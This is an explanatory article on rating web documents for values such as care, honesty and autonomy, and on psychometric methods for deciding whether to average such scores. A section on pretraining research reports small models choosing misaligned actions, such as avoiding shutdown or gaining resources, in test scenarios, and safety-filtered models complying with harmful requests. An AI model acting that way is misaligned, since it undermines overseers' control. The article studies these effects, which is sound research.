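# One score or several: the dimensions of document value ratings and what is lost by averaging them

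## What a document value score measures

A document value score measures how far a text shows a given value, such as honesty or care for others. A language model usually assigns the score by following a rubric, a set of written instructions with a scale. Developers can then use the scores to choose training texts for a new language model. If a rubric covers several values, developers have to decide whether to keep the scores separate or average them into one.

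When web documents are scored from 1 to 5 on care, fairness, honesty and respect for autonomy, a document that scores 5 on the first three and 1 on respect for autonomy has the same average, 4, as a document that scores 4 on all four.

Two documents can have the same average score even if one scores unevenly across the dimensions and the other scores evenly. The uneven one might be a guide for adults whose elderly mother is of sound mind but struggles to live alone. It describes her fears tenderly, divides the work fairly among the siblings, gets the medical facts right and acknowledges what doctors don't know. But it advises the family to choose a care home without asking her, and to overrule her if she objects. The even one might be a town council's leaflet on the same subject that is considerate, balanced, accurate and a little dull, and reminds families that the decision is hers. A developer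 who keeps every document with an average of at least 4 would keep both, and couldn't distinguish them by their averages.

### What the four values mean

A text shows care when it treats the suffering and wellbeing of those it deals with as important. It is fair when it holds everyone to the same standard and gives each side's claims due weight. It is honest when it states what its writer has reason to believe, marks what is uncertain, and does not mislead. It respects autonomy when it leaves competent people to make their own decisions and uses information and reasons, not pressure or trickery, if it tries to influence them. These working definitions overlap a little. A text that tricks its readers fails on both honesty and autonomy, so some of the correlation between those two scores comes from the definitions.

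A document can be about a value without showing it. The prompt in *BACH-V* (2026) has a language model score each word of a paragraph from 0 to 6 by how strongly the word brings a named value to mind. A court report about a fraud could score high for honesty on that scale because honesty is its subject. A document value score in the sense used above depends instead on whether the report itself is honest.

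A scale also needs to distinguish documents that violate a value from documents where it is absent. If a score of 1 for fairness covers both, a cake recipe, which has nothing to do with fairness, gets the same score as a racist pamphlet.

Some scores don't use a rubric. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores samples of pretraining documents for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by measuring how far a model's internal activity points in a direction associated with it. Zero on this scale is the average of the sampled training data. Such a score can rank documents, but unlike a rubric, it has no written description of what a 2 or a 4 means.

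### From a rubric to a kept set

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines data selection as judging each document and deciding whether to keep it for training. The retained documents form the kept set.

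According to *propella-1* (2026), most developers who use a model to judge documents have followed one recipe since 2024. The paper also includes the objection that a single quality score conflates several properties. The recipe comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), whose developers had the large open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A page earned one point for containing some basic information relevant to education, another for addressing elements of education even if superficially, a third for being coherent and suitable for school use, and so on up to five. This additive rubric worked better than the other formats they tried. They also told the model to think of grade-school and middle-school pupils, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

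Running a model of that size over every page of a web corpus would cost far too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts the rating from those numbers. The developers trained the regression on 410,000 of the large model's ratings and held back the other 50,000 for testing. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of their corpus took 6,000 hours of computation on H100 chips. They then rounded its scores to whole numbers and discarded everything below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the corpus.

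The developers chose a cut-off of 3 because, when they trained small models on the sets that different cut-offs produced, it gave the best average on their benchmarks. In a larger run, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, rose from 33% to 37%. The kept set also had more history and education and less business, entertainment and travel. A developer who selected documents for care or honesty should expect similar side effects.

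The small classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at the cut-off. F1 combines precision, the share of passed pages that were good, with recall, the share of good pages that were passed. "Good" meant that Llama had rated the page 3 or more, so the score measures agreement with another model, not with teachers. If Llama's ratings reflect an odd notion of the quality being rated, the classifier will apply that notion to the whole corpus.

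Models sometimes give odd reasons for their scores. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several models as raters of how unsafe web pages were, on a scale from 0 to 5. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, gave a 4 to an article that opened with a joke about the end of the world and described a student's home-made robotic sunglasses. Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The researchers chose a different model as their rater.

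The same method can score several qualities. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores German web pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. A large model rated 500,000 pages on each of the three rubrics, and a separate small model was trained for each rubric. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), another project on educational text, a small model scored 322 million documents in about 72 hours on 32 chips. Scoring documents for care, fairness, honesty and autonomy in the same way would give each document four numbers.

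A selection rule must then turn the four scores into a decision to keep or reject the document. The obvious rule combines them into a composite score, usually the mean, and applies one cut-off to it. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a composite, an equally weighted average of scores for several values, although it rates model responses rather than web documents. When scores are averaged, a high score on one dimension (one of the values the rubric scores separately) compensates for a low score on another. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a different rule, which keeps documents whose value profile is close to a target.

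Some scores are combined before anyone averages across values. Long documents do not fit into a small classifier, so developers cut them into chunks. The *Edu-QuRating* pipeline averages the chunk scores to get a document's score. Maini and colleagues used an embedding classifier to detect danger and took the highest score that any chunk received. Under their rubric, the rater likewise assigned the highest score that applied instead of adding up points. If a long, kindly article contained one manipulative passage, averaging over chunks would nearly hide the passage, whereas using the worst chunk's score would let it decide the result. So even a score for a single value can depend on a choice about whether some passages can compensate for others.

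### Why score documents for values

Developers shape a model's conduct mostly in post-training, the later stage when they teach it with example conversations and feedback. Several groups of researchers suspect that this is late to start. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models already represent five kinds of moral concern separately by the end of pretraining, and that post-training rearranges this structure without creating it. If models pick up their first moral distinctions from web text, the choice of text could matter.

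In the best-known experiment on this point, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied only the text about AI systems. They tested each model on 4,174 short scenarios that offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI achieve a goal such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety.

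The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the scenarios from articles and podcasts. Another model, trained on the same text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave well, did so 9% of the time. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of its training data. The researchers had generated them around the same scenarios, so the textbook scenarios, for which they had generated no documents, are a fairer test. On those, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The gap remained after post-training, when the two models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

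That is a large effect, but the measurement has some weaknesses. Each scenario is a single question with two answers, very different from the long tasks AI systems now work on. The researchers didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds because pretraining was too expensive. The models are also small by current standards.

The evidence for document value scores is also indirect in another way. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents rather than selecting existing ones by value scores. When they did remove text, they used a list of keywords, which lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. Their result supports the belief that pretraining text can change how a model chooses. It does not show whether a rater could find useful texts on the web by scoring them for care or honesty, or whether enough such texts exist. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) studies compassion for animals,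 which is closer to ordinary values, but it also used added synthetic documents.

Selecting training documents has a longer track record for limiting dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction, which cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing. A model trained without recipes for nerve gas has less dangerous information to repeat, but it is harder to say what a model lacks when cruel or manipulative texts are removed.

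The closest thing to a trial of value scoring used the safety scores of Maini and colleagues, and its result is evidence against relying on selection alone. They trained one model on unselected web text and another only on documents with a score of 0, the safest. They then gave both the usual post-training, tuned them a little further on harmless mathematics problems, and counted how often they complied with harmful requests. The model trained on unselected text complied 38.8% of the time, and the one trained only on safe text 43.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. The safe subset was also smaller and narrower, which may have contributed. When they put the unsafe documents back in rewritten form, with context and warnings, and added examples of refusals and moral explanations, the rate fell to 20.0%.

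Tice and colleagues found something similar. After post-training, their model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Both findings come from small models and few runs, but they are evidence against the simple view that each low-scoring document makes a model worse and each high-scoring one makes it better.

Broader schemes have only been proposed. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a course project, proposes that language models assess, filter and revise pretraining data according to principles that the user writes. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2025) proposes using a model to score every document against a written constitution, dropping those on the wrong side of a threshold, training a new model on the rest, and repeating. Young proves that the process must stop, which is easy to show because documents are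 only removed, never added. He reports no experiment, and he concedes that a vague constitution would produce a corpus with the same faults. The single threshold raises the same problem as the two documents about the elderly mother, because a constitution with four principles and one score per document needs some way to weigh the principles against each other.

### Correlation, common cause and sufficiency

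Someone who asks whether value ratings "measure one thing" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

The dimensions correlate if documents that score high for care also tend to score high for fairness, honesty or autonomy. Any such correlation is specific to the rater and the collection of texts. A positive correlation is to be expected across the open web, because spam and abuse are likely to score badly on everything. It could be much weaker among carefully edited articles.

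A factor is an unobserved variable that a statistician infers from the correlations among scores, and a general factor is one related to every dimension. Every dimension can correlate positively with the others even when a single factor is not enough to explain the correlations. If care and fairness correlate at 0.8, honesty and autonomy also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.3, then the documents vary in two ways, and a single factor cannot reproduce both the strong and the weak correlations. Where one factor does fit, it might be a moral quality of the texts, or it might be good prose.

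Whether one number is enough for selecting documents depends on the use, even when the scores share a strong general factor. Suppose the four scores agree so closely that only one document in a thousand resembles the guide that overrules the mother. In a corpus of 322 million documents, the number *Edu-QuRating* scored, that is about 322,000 texts, and a cut-off of 4 on the mean lets all of them through. A developer who wants a model that leaves people to run their own lives might object strongly to including them.

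A developer could sensibly combine four uncorrelated dimensions into one number if they would accept one point less of autonomy for one point more of honesty, much as a shopper adds up the prices of unrelated goods. Correlations help predict how often that trade-off will arise, but the developer still has to decide whether it is fair.

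## How the number of dimensions is estimated

Psychologists developed the standard methods for counting dimensions to find out whether many people's answers to a questionnaire reflect one trait or several. With document value scores, documents replace the people and the values on the rubric replace the questions, but the mathematics is the same. However, most of the evidence below on how well the methods work comes from questionnaires and simulations, not from ratings of web text.

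### From scores to a correlation matrix

Suppose a language model has scored 10,000 web documents from 1 to 5 on care, fairness, honesty and respect for autonomy. A researcher first standardises the scores on each dimension by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation (a measure of spread). A standardised care score of 1.5 means that a document is one and a half standard deviations above the average for care. The correlation between two dimensions is the average, across documents, of the product of their standardised scores. It is 1 when the two standardised scores are the same for every document, 0 when the dimensions have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

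Four dimensions make six pairs, so there are six correlations. The correlation matrix arranges them in a square table, with 1s down the diagonal because each dimension correlates perfectly with itself. The methods below use only this matrix, not the individual documents, so they can miss a pattern that appears in only a few documents. Removing a few rare documents like the guide that overrules the elderly mother would barely change the six correlations.

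### Principal components and their eigenvalues

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four dimensions that varies most from document to document. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would raise the variance without limit. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are four. The eigenvalues add up to 4 because each standardised dimension has a variance of 1.

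When all six correlations equal the same number, r, the first component gives each of the four dimensions the same weight, one half. The sum of the four standardised scores has variance 4 + 12r, and halving the sum divides its variance by four, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3r. The other three eigenvalues are all 1 − r and correspond to differences between dimensions, such as care minus fairness.

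Suppose documents are rated on four dimensions and every pair of dimensions has the same correlation, r. If r is 0.3, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the first component accounts for 1.9/4, or 47.5%, of the variance. If r is 0.8, they are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first component accounts for 85%. The first component is the average of the standardised scores on a different scale, so averaging keeps the same share of the variance and loses more than half of it at r = 0.3. Even at r = 0.8, scores on any one dimension have a typical spread of 0.39 standard deviations among documents with the same average.

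The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For four uncorrelated dimensions it is 4, and for four perfectly correlated ones it is 1. When every pair of dimensions correlates at r = 0.3, it is 16/(1.9² + 3 × 0.7²), or 3.15, and at r = 0.8 it is 1.37. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes measures of this kind as estimating the number of uncorrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. The ratio requires no assumption about what causes the correlations.

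### The common factor model

Factor analysis does involve such an assumption. With one factor, the model for a document's standardised score on dimension i is

score on i = λᵢF + uᵢ

where F is the document's value on the unobserved factor, λᵢ is the loading of dimension i (the strength of its relation to the factor), and uᵢ is a unique part that dimension i shares with no other dimension. The unique parts correlate neither with F nor with each other. It follows that the correlation between any two dimensions must equal the product of their loadings.

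If every pair correlates at r, a single factor with loadings of √r reproduces all six correlations exactly. This holds both at r = 0.3, where the loadings are about 0.55 and the participation ratio is above 3, and at r = 0.8, where the loadings are about 0.89 and the participation ratio is close to 1. Revelle and Condon, in *unidim*, propose an index of how well a scale measures just one thing, which would equal its maximum of 1 in both cases.

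A one-factor model fits when F alone makes the dimensions correlate, even if F is weak. At r = 0.3, F accounts for only 30% of the variance in each dimension, and the other 70% is unique. The fit of a one-factor model therefore doesn't show how much information would be lost by using a single score.

Principal components and factors are different, though people often treat them as the same thing and many software packages offer both from one menu. A component is a sum of the existing scores, including whatever is unique to each dimension. A factor is a supposed cause of the correlations and leaves the unique parts out. At r = 0.3, the first component accounts for 47.5% of each dimension's variance and the factor for 30%. The component's figure is higher because each dimension is itself part of the sum. Factor analysts exclude the unique parts by replacing the 1s on the diagonal of the matrix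 with estimates of each dimension's communality, the share of its variance that comes from common factors.

The product rule also gives a quick test of whether one factor is enough. The loadings of care, fairness, honesty and autonomy are λ₁ to λ₄. If there is only one factor, the care–fairness correlation times the honesty–autonomy correlation equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and so does the care–honesty correlation times the fairness–autonomy correlation. In the earlier example, with two pairs at 0.8 and all other correlations at 0.3, the two products are 0.64 and 0.09, so one factor is not enough.

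### Choosing the number of factors

Real correlations never match a model exactly, and in a large enough sample even a small mismatch will be statistically significant. Revelle and Condon argue that a scale with more than three items can never be truly one-dimensional, so it is more useful to ask how close it comes.

An old rule of thumb, named after Henry Kaiser, is to keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, on the grounds that a component should carry more variance than a single dimension does. The trouble is that chance produces some eigenvalues above 1 even when the columns have nothing to do with each other. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, introduced a remedy, now known as parallel analysis:

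1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix.
2. Generate many random tables with the same number of documents and dimensions and similar distributions of scores, but with no relation between the columns. Shuffling each column separately does this.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of every random table, and take the average or the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues, of the second eigenvalues, and so on.
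4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue is larger than the random one in the same position.

*Psychometric properties of the Italian Place Standard Tool for Children* gives a typical example, a 14-item questionnaire for primary-school children. The first eigenvalue was 5.37, above the random data's 95th percentile of 1.88, but the second was 1.46, below the corresponding 1.64. Parallel analysis therefore supported one factor, whereas Kaiser's rule would have kept three.

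Lim (2019) lists several experts who recommend parallel analysis as one of the best methods. But its advantage over Kaiser's rule shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 documents and four dimensions, the random eigenvalues all lie within a few hundredths of 1, so the two methods nearly always agree. Document raters usually have at least this many documents.

In large samples, parallel analysis can also miss a real second factor if all the dimensions correlate strongly. Suppose four dimensions form two pairs, with correlations of a within each pair and b across the pairs. If b is positive and smaller than a, the second eigenvalue is 1 + a − 2b, which exceeds the large-sample cutoff of 1 only if a is more than twice b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the eigenvalue is 1.2, and the researcher correctly keeps two factors. If b rises to 0.5, the eigenvalue falls to 0.8 and the researcher keeps only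 one. One factor still doesn't fit, because it would require the product of the two within-pair correlations (0.64) to equal the product of two cross-pair correlations (0.25).

Some researchers use a version of parallel analysis that puts communalities on the diagonal. In large samples its threshold is close to 0 instead of 1, so it would detect the second factor in this example. It isn't clearly better overall, however. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* cites a simulation study by Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva in which Horn's original version was more accurate. It is sensible to also fit one factor and check which correlations it fails to explain. The misfit is easy to see in the example with 0.8 and 0.5, which has only six correlations. The best single factor predicts 0.6 for all of them, which is 0.2 too low within pairs and 0.1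 too high across pairs.

Coarse scales cause the opposite error, too many factors. Raters usually give whole numbers from 0 to 5 or 1 to 5, and the scores may be distributed differently on each dimension. In an extreme case, there are only two grades, low and high. Half of the documents score high for care and 90% score high for honesty, perhaps because outright deception is rare. Even if a single underlying quality determined both scores, so that every document high in care was also high in honesty, the two columns would correlate at only 0.33. Dimensions with similar distributions would correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, and the researcher might mistake them for a separate factor. The effect is weaker with five or six grades but doesn't disappear.

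Many researchers use polychoric correlations, which assume that the ordered grades are cuts along continuous variables and estimate how strongly those variables correlate. *Risky Business*, a study of factor analysis with survey data, recommends them over ordinary correlations but warns that they are "no panacea". It found that with ten or more items, the risk of finding too many dimensions remained high, even under parallel analysis. Rare grades add to this risk because some combinations of scores then hardly ever occur. *Assessing Emotional and Social Intelligence in Portuguese Youth* notes that such sparse data, and clusters of similar items, can lead researchers to keep narrow factors with little meaning. That study weighed parallel analysis against theory and against whether the factors made sense.

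### A general factor alongside narrower ones

A rubric might have both a general factor and some narrower clusters. Everything could correlate because decent documents tend to do well on all the values, while honesty and accuracy correlate more closely still. The bifactor model allows for this. Each dimension loads on a general factor G and on one group factor S, which it shares only with the dimensions in its cluster:

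score on i = gᵢG + sᵢS + uᵢ

All of the factors are uncorrelated. *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling* (Reise, Scheines and colleagues, 2013) uses two measures of how strong the general factor is. Explained common variance is the sum of the squared general loadings divided by the sum of all the squared loadings, general and group. Omega hierarchical is the square of the summed general loadings divided by the variance of the total score. Omega hierarchical is more relevant to someone who intends to average the dimensions, because it is the share of the average's variance that comes from the general factor.

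The example with two pairs correlated at 0.8 and all other correlations at 0.3 fits this model. The general factor produces the 0.3 that all the dimensions share, so each dimension's general loading is √0.3, or 0.55. The remaining 0.5 within each pair comes from a group factor, with loadings of √0.5, or 0.71. Explained common variance is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The total score has a variance of 9.6, of which the general factor contributes 4.8. Omega hierarchical is therefore 0.50, so half of the variation in the average does not come from the general factor, even though every dimension loads on it.

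When group factors affect more than a fifth of the correlations, Reise and colleagues tentatively suggest benchmarks of more than 0.60 for explained common variance and more than 0.70 for omega hierarchical. When group factors affect fewer correlations, the strength of the general factor matters less. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* used higher benchmarks of 0.70 and 0.80, and treated them as aids to interpretation instead of strict rules.

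Reise and colleagues developed the benchmarks to identify when a researcher could fit a single factor to data with several and still estimate that factor's relation to an outside variable with less than 10% bias. They used 120 artificial structures in which the group factors were all the same size and no item belonged to two of them. A developer would want to know more than this, because a set of value scores could pass both benchmarks while some documents with high averages scored very badly on autonomy.

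Omega hierarchical also rises with the number of items. In one of the artificial structures, with 36 items in 12 small groups, it reached 0.86 even though the general factor explained only 41% of the common variance. The group factors largely cancel out when that many items go into one total. So a high value can be a good reason to trust a total score as a measure of the general factor without justifying discarding the separate scores.

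Four scores are too few for most of these estimates. With three dimensions, a one-factor model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it will nearly always fit. With four dimensions, it has four loadings to fit six correlations, which leaves some room for a poor fit. According to Revelle and Condon, an ordinary two-factor model needs at least five variables, and a proper estimate of a general factor with group factors beneath it needs at least six. The calculation for the two pairs worked only because the example specified which dimensions belonged together and gave both members of each pair equal loadings. A researcher with real data would have to assume both in advance.

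A better plan is to score each value with several questions. For honesty, the rubric could ask a separate question about each of the three parts of its working definition. Three questions for each of the four values would give twelve columns, enough to estimate one general factor plus a group factor for each value.

Even then, a good fit is weak evidence for the bifactor model, because the model is so flexible. Strauss and Preacher note that bifactor structures often fit well and that researchers may choose them too often. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues point out that comparing how well two models fit is informative only if both are equally able to fit any data. The correlations in the two-pair example also fit a model with no general factor and two factors that correlate at 0.375, so they can't show which model is right. Omega hierarchical and explained common variance at least show how much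 a general factor would account for if there is one.

### Why a high alpha does not show one factor

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a set of scores measures one thing. For k standardised dimensions with an average correlation of r̄, alpha is

kr̄ / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

Only the number of dimensions and the average correlation appear in this formula. How the correlations are arranged makes no difference.

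*What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) illustrates this with two sets of four items. In the first, every pair of items correlates at 0.30. In the second, two separate pairs correlate at 0.70 and all the others at 0.10. The average correlation is 0.30 in both sets, so alpha is 0.63 in both, although the second set has two clusters. The table also includes the earlier examples. For the sets with two pairs, omega hierarchical again assumes equal loadings within each pair.

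| Correlations among four dimensions | Share of first component | Participation ratio | Alpha | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.3 | 47.5% | 3.15 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All at 0.8 | 85% | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two pairs at 0.8, the rest at 0.3 | 60% | 2.20 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Two pairs at 0.7, the rest at 0.1 | 47.5% | 2.65 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Cortina's two sets also have the same first eigenvalue, so the share of the first component can't distinguish them either. Omega hierarchical does distinguish them, with values of 0.63 and 0.21. The participation ratio is higher for the set with a single factor, because it counts the unique variance of each dimension towards the total, and unique variance is large when every correlation is only 0.3. The "number of dimensions" can therefore mean either the number of shared causes or the number of directions in which documents differ. The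 second is usually more relevant to a developer deciding whether to average, provided that the differences are real and not noise.

Alpha becomes even less informative as the number of items grows. Cortina calculates that an alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten. He also cites an earlier simulation in which a ten-item test built from five unrelated factors had an alpha of 0.81. When Revelle and Condon combined two unrelated sets of questions into one 24-item scale, alpha was about 0.8 but omega hierarchical was below 0.1. A long rubric could easily have a high alpha while combining unrelated values.

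Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a total score. Reliability is the share of the score's variance that isn't random error. The bound is useful, but a total score can be highly reliable and still combine several different things.

### Random error and repeated ratings

Random error makes dimensions look more separate than they are. If a rater's scores for the same document vary at random between 3 and 4 on both care and honesty, the errors in the two scores are unrelated and weaken the correlation between care and honesty ratings. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction over a century ago, and Del Giudice (2024) discusses its modern uses in *Disattenuation magic*. The usual form divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities.

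Suppose every pair of values correlates at 0.55 and every score has a reliability of 0.65. The estimated correlation between the error-free scores is then 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85. This correction raises the first component's share of the variance from 66% to 88% and lowers the participation ratio from 2.1 to 1.3, so most of the apparent second dimension was noise.

The corrected correlation is sensitive to the reliability estimate. A reliability of 0.75 would give 0.73, a reliability of 0.55 would give 1, and anything lower would give an impossible value above 1. Researchers should report a range, especially if they estimated the reliability from a small sample.

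The correlation matrix alone can't show how reliable each score is. In the one-factor model, the unique variance of each score combines random error with specific variance, which is real differences between documents that concern only that dimension. Revelle and Condon point out that researchers can't separate the two without repeated measurements. When every pair correlates at 0.3, each dimension has 70% unique variance. If all of that is error, the reliability is 0.3 and the error-free scores correlate perfectly, so four separate scores would be pointless. If none of it is error, the values correlate at only 0.3, and averaging them would discard a lot of information.

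To find out how much of the variance in care scores is error, the researcher has the documents scored again and correlates the two sets of scores. If that correlation is 0.65, error makes up 35% of the variance. The common factor accounts for 30%, which leaves 35% for real differences specific to care.

When a language model is the rater, running the same prompt twice may not be enough to estimate reliability. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports a small pilot in which a model gave each of 20 short answers the same score on both runs. The estimated reliability was therefore 1, and would have been however bad the scores were. Repeating a prompt captures only the randomness in how the model generates its output, not how much the scores depend on the wording of the instructions. If a developer uses one wording throughout, its peculiarities affect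 the scores of the whole corpus. Zhu recommends scoring the same texts under several wordings. Three are probably too few, because in his simulations with three wordings, the estimated dependability of a single wording ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of simulated studies.

Zhu's main experiment also bears on alpha. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten yes-or-no items and compared its verdicts with known correct ones. The yes-or-no version of alpha was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the model got 4.7% of the items wrong. Independent errors at that rate would have lowered alpha to about 0.47, but the model tended to make several errors on the same answer, which raised it again. The experiment used only one model, and marking science answers is more clear-cut than judging care or fairness. But the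 mechanism is general, because errors that occur together on different items raise alpha in the same way as real agreement between the items.

The same mechanism can undermine Spearman's correction, which assumes that the errors in different scores are independent. If one prompt asks for all four values at once, a generous reading on that run may raise all four scores together, so the observed correlation is already too high before the researcher divides it by the reliability. Spearman's original formula reduces this problem somewhat because it uses at least two independent series of observations of each variable and correlates the series with each other. A researcher can do the same by correlating care scores from one wording with honesty scores from another. If the correlation is 0.55 within a run but only 0.45 across runs, the corrected figure falls from 0.85 to 0.69.

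This removes only errors that change from one run to the next. If a model consistently rates polished prose higher on both kindness and honesty (a halo effect), the two ratings will correlate in every run and under every wording, and a factor analysis will include that correlation in the general factor.

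## Why scores can correlate when the values do not

A rater who likes a document overall may score it higher on everything, which makes the value scores correlate. The scores can also correlate when the rater makes no mistakes, because of which documents are in the corpus.

### The mix of documents

Suppose a rater scores the documents in a corpus for care and honesty, where 0 means the text doesn't show the value at all. Four in five documents are recipes, parts lists, sports results and similar texts that score 0 on both. In the other fifth, the scores for each value average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a document's care score is independent of its honesty score.

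Across the whole corpus, the two scores correlate at 0.88. Each has an overall average of 0.6. The covariance is the average product of the two scores minus the product of their averages, which is 0.2 × 3 × 3 − 0.6², or 1.44. The variance of each score is 0.2 × (3² + 1²) − 0.6², or 1.64. Dividing 1.44 by 1.64 gives 0.88. More generally, if a share p of the documents has value content, and their scores are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the correlation is

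r = (1 − p)μ² / (σ² + (1 − p)μ²)

A document with a care score of 3 has value content, so its honesty score is probably well above 0. But the care score doesn't help predict whether the honesty score is 2 or 4.

With four such dimensions, the usual methods would all suggest a single dimension. The first component would account for 91% of the variance, Cronbach's alpha would be 0.97, and a one-factor model would fit exactly. Scoring the documents again wouldn't help, because the scores contain no error. The factor reflects a real difference, but only between texts that have value content and texts that don't. One number would be enough to find the texts that do, but it would hide most of the differences among them. Even if care and honesty correlated at −0.5 within the 20% of texts that have value content, so that warmer texts tended to be less truthful, they would still correlate at 0.82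 across the corpus.

The example assumes that care and honesty always appear in the same documents. If only half of the documents with care content also had honesty content, and only half of those with honesty content also had care content, the correlation would fall to 0.33.

Any scale that runs from "absent" to "strongly present" carries this risk. The additive FineWeb rubric is such a scale for educational content, and a value rubric modelled on it would probably give most of the web a 0 or a 1 on every value. A signed scale runs from negative scores for clear violation of the value, through 0 for neither, to positive scores for clear respect. If the texts with value content violate the value as often and as strongly as they respect it, their average is 0 and the correlation disappears, however many neutral texts, such as recipes, the corpus contains. Otherwise, some correlation remains.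 If those texts average +1 with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.17. If they average +2 with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.76. If a rater rarely gives negative scores, a signed scale works like one that runs from "absent" to "strongly present".

Another remedy is to let raters answer "not applicable" and to calculate correlations only over documents where both values apply. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, asked raters to decide whether a text was an argument before scoring its quality, and also let them answer "cannot judge". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave language models a similar option on most of their scales and left the abstentions out of their calculations, so their tables cover slightly different sets of ratings. Missing scores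 are a minor problem in a study, but a developer selecting documents must also decide what to do with a text that has an honesty score and no autonomy score.

Neither remedy removes the correlation that arises when types of document differ on every dimension. Suppose half of a corpus is spam that averages 2 out of 5 on both care and honesty, and half is edited text that averages 4 on both. Within each half, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.7. The correlation across the whole corpus is still 0.67, entirely because of the gap between spam and edited text. Researchers should therefore report correlations within each type of document as well as for the whole corpus.

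### Halo

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described ratings that army officers had given their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The scores correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than he thought the qualities themselves could. He thought that each officer formed a general opinion of a man and let it influence every rating, an effect he called a halo.

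A modest halo can produce a substantial correlation. If four qualities of documents are unrelated, but a rater moves each score halfway towards the document's own average, the scores correlate at 0.43. The average doesn't change, so someone who looks only at the composite score won't notice the halo. The guide that tells a family to overrule their elderly mother would receive 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5 instead of 5, 5, 5 and 1. A developer who rejects everything below 2 on autonomy would then keep the guide.

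If the halo comes from something irrelevant to the rubric, such as polished prose, the average is wrong too.

High correlations among a rater's scores don't prove halo, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. In HelpSteer2, a public set of human ratings of chatbot replies, correctness correlates with overall helpfulness at 0.94. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the ratings partly reflect something other than the named criterion. But a wrong answer is seldom helpful, so much of the correlation could be genuine. To demonstrate halo, a researcher needs either an independent estimate of how strongly the qualities correlate or a set of texts in which they don't.

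### An audit of twelve essay raters

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to measure halo in 12 language models that marked student essays. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection began. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, each time rating all five of the exam's competencies in a single call.

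To separate halo from real correlation, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a rater's five residuals for an essay are usually all positive or all negative, the rater tends to score whole essays too high or too low for their estimated quality. The average correlation among a model's residuals was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49.

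The raw correlations between competencies were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli doesn't treat these as evidence of halo, because students who are good at one part of writing tend to be good at the others. The scores from human markers correlated at 0.64.

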